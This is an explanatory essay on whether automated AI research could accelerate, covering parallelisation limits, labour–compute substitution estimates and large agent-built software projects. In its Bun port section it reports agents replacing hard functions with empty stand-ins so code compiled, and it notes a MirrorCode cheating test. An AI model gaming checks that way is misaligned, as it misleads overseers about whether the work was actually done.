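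One reader objected that a thousand research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that the difficulty of managing them would grow faster than their number. The reader accepted the overall model but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. Greenblatt agreed that such losses could be severe. He replied that even with a λ of 0.4, about the lowest value he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers would be as good as making the original workers about five times faster. The AI researchers would also be 50 times faster, so most of the gain would come from their speed.

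Another objection is that SlowCorp would need 500 million chips, or 625,000 per researcher, to use the same total computing power in a week, and it couldn't finish an ordinary training run in that time. The reader argued that AI companies have adapted their methods to the present ratio of staff to chips, so a SlowCorp dropped into today's world would fail for reasons that don't apply to AutomatedCorp. A SlowCorp that had always worked under those conditions would be a fairer comparison, but nobody knows how well it would do. Greenblatt and Lifland had pointed out that the computing power used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but the reader answered that this growth was gradual and gave the field time to adapt.

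This last objection seems to me the most damaging, because the argument depends on readers having a sound intuition about SlowCorp. -

 The thought experiment is still useful for exposing inconsistent beliefs, but the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses and no experiment supports them.

### Thirty times as many agents, thirty times as fast

Whether extra labour comes as more workers or as faster ones makes a large difference to any estimate. The definition of a superhuman coder in AI 2027 shows how large. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define it as an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, and that meets two further conditions:

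- With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The tasks include writing the code for an experiment, but not deciding which experiments to run. A company with 1,000 research engineers would have 30,000 such agents, and each would do in a day what takes the best engineer a month.

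Multiplying the two factors gives 900 times the labour. One way to convert this into output is to treat all of it as extra staff working in parallel. The other is to apply λ only to the number of agents and count their speed in full, because faster work also shortens serial time:

All parallel: 900^0.4 ≈ 15

Speed as serial: 30 × 30^0.4 ≈ 117

At a λ of 0.7, the same calculations give 117 and 324. These figures only illustrate the formula and assume that every other input is unlimited. In practice, an agent that writes an experiment in minutes may still wait days for the result, and limited computing power would reduce the gain further.

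### A ceiling on useful staff

Both calculations imply that, with any fixed λ above zero, a project can reach any speed if it has enough staff. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. At λ = 0.4, a thousandfold increase in output takes about 32 million times the staff, but the formula still allows it.

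Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A second identical factory can double the number of robots made, but a second research team adds little if it does the same work as the first.

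He therefore adds a ceiling to the usual models:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelisation technology

Raw input includes researchers, human or artificial. Parallelisation technology means the tools for dividing and coordinating work and recombining the results, such as a factory simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once, or software for running teams of AI agents. If a project's tools could coordinate only 20,000 researchers, AutomatedCorp's other 180,000 would add nothing until the tools improved. With Greenblatt and Lifland's λ of 0.3, the gain from headcount would then be 1.6 times instead of 3.2.

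Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past. Automation could reverse this by increasing the number of researchers very quickly. What happens then depends on how fast the tools improve:

1. If they improve at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the ceiling makes no difference and the standard models hold.
2. If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
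3. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and all copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. But copies of one model also tend to share biases, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

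He doesn't estimate the ceiling, and says that hardly anyone has studied it. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The time is fixed because research also slows down as the easy improvements run out, and in a poorly designed experiment, researchers could mistake this slowdown for a limit on staff. However, retraining a small model takes little compute, so the ceiling might be much lower for agents working on a full-sized one.

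## Whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power

Researchers, whether people or AI agents, need chips to test their ideas for improving a full-sized model. An AI project therefore has two main research inputs, labour and research compute. Researchers think of changes to try, write the code and interpret the results, while the chips run the experiments. A project can't skip these experiments because theory rarely shows in advance which changes will help.

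Suppose a project has 100 researchers who each prepare one experiment a week, and enough chips to finish 50 experiments a week. After ten weeks, 500 experiments are waiting, and a new one will take another ten weeks to reach the front of the queue. Hiring 100 more researchers would lengthen the queue without increasing the number of experiments finished. If the project had its original 100 researchers but enough chips to finish 200 experiments a week, half the chips would be idle, and buying more wouldn't help until researchers prepared more experiments.

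Researchers can trade labor for computing power, and the reverse, to some extent. They can drop weak ideas earlier, test on smaller models, or stop a run as soon as it looks likely to fail. If these savings halve the compute each experiment needs, the same chips finish 100 experiments a week and the queue stops growing. A team with spare chips can instead have a program try thousands of settings, so the researchers don't have to work out which ones are promising.

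### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how far this exchange can go with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a project that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ per cent. The usual formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input the project has:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

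Y is research output, L is labour and K is research compute, all measured relative to a starting point. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters at that point. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = L^α × K^(1−α), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and extra labour can always raise output further, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and a fixed amount of compute caps output.

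With α at 0.5, ten times the labour and the same chips, the results are:

σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1): Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

σ = 1 (ρ = 0): Y = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5): Y = (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)² ≈ 4.3

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
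| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 6 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | None |

Forecasting the effect of multiplying a project's labour by ten doesn't require a very precise value of σ, because any value from 0.71 to 1 gives roughly the same result. The results differ a lot when labour is multiplied by a hundred.

The result also depends on α, labour's weight in the formula, and 0.5 is probably too high. Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that AI companies spend 59 to 75 per cent of their research money on compute, with a central figure of about two-thirds. In competitive markets, an input's share of spending should match its weight in the formula, which would make α about one-third. Ten times the labour would then give only 1.4 times the output at a σ of 0.5, 2.2 times at 1 and 3 times at 2.

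None of these figures includes coordination losses, because the formula assumes that doubling both inputs doubles output. A forecaster can account for the losses by raising each figure to the power of the parallelisation exponent. With an exponent of 0.6, the 3.2 in the Cobb-Douglas case falls to 2.

### Four laboratories and two answers

Forecasters lack direct evidence about σ, so they have used values from studies of manufacturing. In one case discussed in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would cap a project with fixed chips at about six times its present output. Forethought, a research organisation, considers the comparison weak. Studies of this kind often observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, whereas a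 forecast about AI agents may involve factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of faster or cleverer ones. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI laboratories themselves. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. They assumed that each laboratory chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case, the mix should follow prices:

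ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Most of the data needed some guesswork:

- Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind (2014 to 2023) and OpenAI (2016 to 2018). Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with job postings, news reports and salary websites such as Glassdoor and levels.fyi.
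- Compute prices were rental rates collected by Epoch AI for the chips each laboratory was probably using, converted into operations per dollar.
- For research compute, they took a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates each laboratory used to train its notable models. They based this on a report by The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied the same ratio to every laboratory and year.

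They then ran the estimate in two ways. Using raw compute gave a σ of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. The second version replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory could run, measured as its research compute divided by its training compute, and gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. With α at 0.5, ten times the staff would produce 4.6 times the output if σ is 2.58, and no extra output if σ is zero.

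The contradiction comes from how the price of compute is measured. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Buyers do this when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. But the largest training runs grew even faster than compute became cheaper. Suppose the price of an operation falls to a tenth while the largest run grows a hundredfold. An experiment at 1 per cent of the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before. If the price is measured per experiment of this kind, the laboratories spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as buyers do when they can't replace it.

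Whitfill and Wu found one reason to prefer the near-frontier version. If raw compute were the right measure, controlling for the size of training runs should have left σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. This argument fails if both versions are wrong, because adding a control can then make the bias worse.

The near-frontier estimate also has a serious weakness. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) partly results from how the equation is set up. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio has changed. The ratio is doubtful even for 2024, the one year with a source. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated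 that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs. The two figures may be compatible if The Information's "training" includes a lot of experimentation.

Readers of an earlier version raised further objections to the data. One calculated that the method implied OpenAI spent about $30 million a year on research compute in 2023 and 2024, when the company was known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024. Whitfill and Wu replied that an undercount leaves σ unchanged as long as its size is unrelated to prices, but accepted that the gap was a reason for more doubt. Another reader suspected that the laboratories don't choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu agreed that hiring very quickly adds costs and that large buyers of chips may get discounts, neither of which the model includes. A third objection was that better algorithms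 let researchers do more with each operation, so the effective price of compute fell faster than rental rates. This would change the raw-compute estimate but not the near-frontier one, because the efficiency gain applies equally to experiments and training runs and cancels out.

Whitfill and Wu found the same contradiction when they used only recent years, left out 2024 or looked at DeepMind alone. So the result depends mainly on how a forecaster counts compute, and data from four laboratories can't show which way of counting is right.

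### Does a small experiment teach enough?

People who doubt that compute will limit a project often point, as Greenblatt and Lifland did, to the ten-million-fold growth in research compute since 2012. The labour devoted to leading models has grown perhaps a thousandfold. If σ were 0.5 and both inputs mattered equally today, the formula implies that 10 per cent more researchers in 2012 would have raised output by only about 0.001 per cent. An effect that small is hard to believe, which counts against a low σ for raw compute.

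The usual reply is that raw compute is the wrong measure, because a project needs experiments near the size of its largest training run. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, or even harm it, so developers test promising changes again at larger sizes. Some techniques may not work in small models at all. A researcher who could only use models like GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, might never have discovered how to train a model to reason at length or use tools. On this view, growth in compute has not allowed more of these large experiments, because the largest training runs have grown as well.

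This reply also has a problem, because laboratories still pay a great deal for extra researchers, who should be worth very little by now if the number of useful experiments has stayed flat while staff multiplied. One possible explanation is that effective labour has grown much less than headcount because of coordination losses and the lower average ability of later recruits. It may have grown only tenfold over a decade, though that number is a guess.

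Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some of the little evidence there is. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Half could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

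Barnett's figures support both sides, and the answer depends largely on which innovations mattered most. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a large part of the measured efficiency gains might come from a handful of innovations that work better the more compute a developer uses. If so, the half of Barnett's list that took the least compute to develop may have contributed much less than half of the progress.

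Forethought makes two arguments against the near-frontier view. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. Second, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the real constraint, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

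The second argument is weaker for a single project than for the world. If a laboratory uses a hundred times as much compute on both its largest run and its experiments, it can run the same number of experiments at the same size relative to that run. Based on Josh You's estimate, OpenAI had enough research compute outside its final training runs in 2024 for about 900 experiments, each using 1 per cent of the compute that went into those runs. The real number was lower because some of that compute went to synthetic data and unreleased models, but a project can still learn a lot from hundreds of such experiments a year.

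A project that is short of chips can also aim for a smaller model. If it cuts the planned training run to a tenth of the size, the same research compute is enough for ten times as many experiments at 1 per cent of the new scale. This is only worthwhile if the extra experiments improve the algorithms enough to more than make up for the smaller run.

Efficiency gains may also raise the limit over the life of a project. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the formula describes how inputs combine within a single period. It leaves out what the project learns from one period to the next. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability the following year, on the same chips. The ceilings in the table therefore apply to the pace of work at one time, and a project lasting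 several years could raise them. Efficiency gains help less if the useful experiments are always on models near the frontier and the frontier advances too.

Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because AI researchers it consulted could think of many uses for abundant labour, such as better-designed experiments and faster code at every stage. It expects little difference between the two ends of that range until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by 10 if σ is 0.83 and by 32 if σ is 1, a threefold difference that would matter to a planner.

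### When agents and experiments share the chips

Labour and compute are harder to separate when AI agents do part of the research, because the agents also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three research inputs: human researchers, experimental compute, and the inference compute that runs the agents. A project with a fixed number of chips has to take some from experiments to run more agents.

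If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, its research effort grows at the average rate of the three inputs, weighted by spending:

growth in effort = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

S is an input's share of research spending and g is its growth rate, with L for researchers, E for experiments and K for agents. If a laboratory spends 30 per cent of its research budget on researchers, doubling their number while keeping the other inputs fixed would raise its research effort by about 23 per cent. But the shares can shift quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They found no public figures for what any laboratory spends on such agents relative to other research inputs.

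Spending more on agents may soon stop producing gains. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small model that Trammell proposed for testing large groups of agents. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence.

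The economists also made a rough calibration. They asked how much a better model would have to raise research productivity for progress to keep speeding up in a laboratory that added no staff or chips. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score:

1. They assumed that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, which makes the return to research 1.
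2. They used a slope of 6.5 between the logarithm of training compute and the index, and assumed that better algorithms raise the score as much as extra compute does.
3. Each extra point on the index must then raise research productivity by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Engineers at Anthropic reported that a recent Claude model had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, which gives about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Total research output also rises by less than productivity on human tasks, because experiments still need compute. On these numbers, a laboratory still needs more people and chips to keep accelerating.

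Changing one input can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they derived from the engineers' reports. But if the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4 per cent per point. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft.

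Better data would have to come from the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments, agents and data, with staff broken down by seniority and by whether they work in research or engineering. They also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings on substitution inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are both among the nine economists. They suggest that a laboratory give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, and compare what the teams achieve. Ho and Whitfill had proposed a similar trial with random compute budgets. They warned that testing whether the results hold at the largest scale would take as much compute as a leading training run, and few organisations have that much.

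It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The last answer would help separate coordination losses from a shortage of one input. But the answers about doubling would reveal little about σ. With α at 0.5, twice the researchers would raise output by 33 per cent at a σ of 0.5, by 41 per cent at 1 and by 46 per cent at 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would distinguish the cases far better, though hardly any manager has seen a team grow that much while its computing power stayed the same.

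## The largest projects AI agents have completed on their own

An AI agent that helps an engineer with one function at a time changes a staffing estimate only slightly, but agents that can finish a whole job without an engineer change it much more. Tests and demonstrations from 2026 give some idea of how large such a job can be and how much people had to prepare before the agents could start.

### Rebuilding programs without their source code

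Epoch AI designed MirrorCode to find the largest software project that AI can complete alone. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, helped develop the test and funded the work (Rein 2026, *MirrorCode*). The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 targets include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics (Epoch AI, *MirrorCode*). One of the largest is Pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has about 61,000 lines (Clark 2026, *Import AI 466*).

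A task works as follows:

1. The agent receives the finished program, which it can run with any input but can't open. It also gets the documentation and some example tests.
2. It finds out how the program behaves by running it, then designs and writes its own version in a set language, without internet access.
3. It can check its version against the visible tests as often as it likes.
4. After it submits, the testers move its code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. They run hundreds or thousands of tests and compare the output with the original's, character by character.
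5. The task counts as solved only if every test passes. The testers hide 34 per cent of the tests on average, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers.

Epoch AI also instructed an agent to cheat, and it found no way to do so under the current set-up.

Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, but a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, no model solved any of the largest tasks at launch, so this run presumably failed. Models that fail a task still typically pass at least 90 per cent of its tests.

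In the best-known success, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The model's best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one that involved an obscure way of editing dates. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect, although it doesn't count as solving the task under the strict rule.

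Epoch AI estimates that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. This range is a judgement and is not based on timing anyone. At 40 hours a week, it comes to 80 to 680 hours, which would make the agent between 6 and 49 times as fast.

At nominal ratings, COCOMO II gives 62 person-months for 16,000 lines, or about 9,400 hours, which is 14 times the top of Epoch AI's range. The formula covers the whole development of a new product, including its design and the work of satisfying a customer, but someone rebuilding gotree can settle any question about what it should do by running the original.

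The models may have seen the original source code in training, since most of the target programs are open source. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56 per cent of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 44 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32 per cent. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 per cent, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the launch scores probably understate what agents can do now.

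Epoch AI's leaderboard uses different rules from the launch, so its scores are not comparable with the launch scores. It covers only the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages. Each model gets three attempts at each task. Each attempt is limited to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The 19-day run would exceed the time limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months.

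### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In a larger project in February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Carlini asked a team of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and this one had to be good enough to build the core of the Linux operating system. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor and passes 99 per cent of most compiler test suites.

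The agents had no manager. Each one chose a task, claimed it by writing a short file in a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and started again in a fresh session. Since each new session started with no memory of the project, Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes for later sessions.

He put most of his own effort into the tests and tools around them. He found high-quality test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs with the new compiler, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he built a system that checked every change. He also specified part of the compiler's internal design.

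The most important human contribution came when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, they had each worked on a different failing test. Linux was one enormous test, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini built a new test system that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, a standard open-source compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the bug had to involve the selected files, so different agents could work on different bugs again. Trammell's ceiling on useful staff depends on coordination tools like this one, which a person had to supply.

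The compiler has serious gaps. The agents couldn't get it to generate 16-bit startup code small enough for Linux on ordinary PC processors, so it uses GCC for that part. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still unreliable. Even with all its optimisations on, it produces slower code than GCC with optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes often broke something else.

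The nominal effort formula gives 465 person-months for 100,000 lines. If Carlini worked full-time for the two weeks, he spent about half a person-month, which would make the agents' help worth a factor of roughly 900. But the two sides of this comparison measure different things:

- The 465 person-months buy a finished product that has passed an acceptance review. Carlini says his compiler is not yet a drop-in replacement for a real one.
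- The agents started with ready-made test suites and a working compiler to compare against. A team developing a new product has to create its own tests and settle what the product should do.
- The line count may be inflated. Models often rewrite functions that already exist, and Carlini had one agent do nothing but merge duplicates. If a careful programmer needed half as many lines, the formula would give 217 person-months.
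- The 465 person-months also assume nominal ratings. With 50,000 lines, the best scale factors, and analysts and programmers at the 90th percentile, the estimate falls to 56 person-months.
- Carlini had set earlier Claude models the same project, and the two weeks leave out any work he carried over from those attempts.

The gotree result also suggests that the formula's estimates are too high. If the formula is at least 14 times too high for the compiler as well, a person would need at most about 33 person-months to build it. The gain would still be large, but it would be a factor of dozens instead of hundreds, and the compiler is incomplete.

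### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it mainly in Zig, which has programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used AI agents in May 2026 to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices, with up to 64 agents working at once. Most of the agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

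Sumner made the two main design decisions himself. The agents would translate everything at once, and they would keep the existing structure instead of improving it. The work then went through these stages:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide.
2. Agents traced how long the program needed each piece of memory and recorded the results in a table. Sumner read the guide and the table.
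3. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files.
4. Agents translated the rest. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that it was wrong.
5. Agents worked through some 16,000 compiler errors, then through the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days, so the agents spent most of the time making the code compile and pass tests. They could do that because Bun already had a test suite with around a million checks, which worked with either version because it was written in TypeScript.

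Sumner also had to supervise the port, and he monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo one another's work with version-control commands. Later, some got the code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the agents' instructions after each problem.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, which is 3 person-years, or 6,000 hours. That is roughly 750 working days, nearly 70 times the 11 days of one engineer's time that the project took. The nominal effort formula gives about 2,950 person-months, some 80 times his estimate, but it doesn't suit translated code.

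This figure covers only the time until the tests passed and Sumner merged the code. The team then went through 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known regressions (things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one). It hadn't made a stable release by 8 July. About 4 per cent of the Rust code was in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory, and the team expected to keep reducing that share. The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

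Willison (2026) found outside evidence that the port works. The installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contains the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun. Anthropic also reports that individual developers there ported ten other code packages in a month, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines.

### How METR measures a time horizon

These builds are single cases that somebody chose to publish. METR tries to measure the general limit with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, and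 for some it relies on estimates. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 per cent time horizon (the value of t at which P is 0.5), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, an agent has an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 64-hour one.

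The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also averages very uneven results. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so METR needs tasks that the agent fails about half the time. The strongest agents now solve most of the tasks, so their estimates depend on a few very long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. For example,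 METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but changed those of earlier models less.

MirrorCode shows that the horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Epoch AI estimates that gotree is an 80- to 680-hour task, about five to forty times the 16-hour limit. But an agent rebuilding gotree can check any detail against the original, which is rarely possible in ordinary work.

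METR published new measurements in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

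### From 16 hours to 100 person-years

One way to forecast when agents could complete a large project alone is to extend METR's trend. A project of 100 person-years takes 200,000 hours, so the horizon has to double about 13.6 times:

log₂(200,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 13.6

METR first estimated that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. Newsroom America now gives a doubling time of four months, and METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update of January 2026 put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, estimates growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

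| Doubling time | From 16 hours to 1 person-year | From 16 hours to 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 110 days | 2.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | 7.9 years |

Counting from May 2026, agents would first complete a 100-person-year project between autumn 2029 and spring 2034. The date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting value, because a 20 per cent error in the starting value shifts it by only a third of a doubling time. There are several reasons to expect the doubling time to lengthen or to mean less than it seems to.

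Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time fitted to the years when models were progressing through the 2-to-30-minute range would be too short for later progress.

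Growth may also slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace largely to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 per cent success on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR likens the people it times to new hires, who know less about a project than its regular staff.

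A 50 per cent horizon means that half of the attempts at projects of that length fail. The Bun port cost about $28 for each hour of human work that Sumner thinks it replaced. At that price, one attempt at a project of 100 person-years would cost $5.5 million, and a developer would need two attempts on average to get one success.

### Projects that don't divide into tasks

Steve Newman, one of the creators of Google Docs, argued in late 2025 that large projects need skills that smaller ones don't (*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Second Thoughts). He was answering a forecaster who thought that planning, spotting mistakes and breaking up work are the same skills at any scale. If the forecaster is right, an agent that can manage a month of work would soon be able to manage a project of any length.

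Newman drew on two of his own projects. The first was Writely, which later became Google Docs. Three people built the early version in four months, or 1 person-year. The work was difficult, but they could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they appeared.

The second was Scalyr, a service for searching the records that large web applications produce. A team that grew to dozens of engineers built it over ten years, using roughly 100 person-years of work. With thousands of servers, fixing faults one by one was hopeless, so the engineers had to find patterns in a month of faults and make one change that would prevent a whole category. When the company lost its largest customer, they spent months deciding what its real advantage was, then several years rebuilding the system around it. Newman says he couldn't have done this work in 2005, and that the habits that produced Writely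 would often have hindered it.

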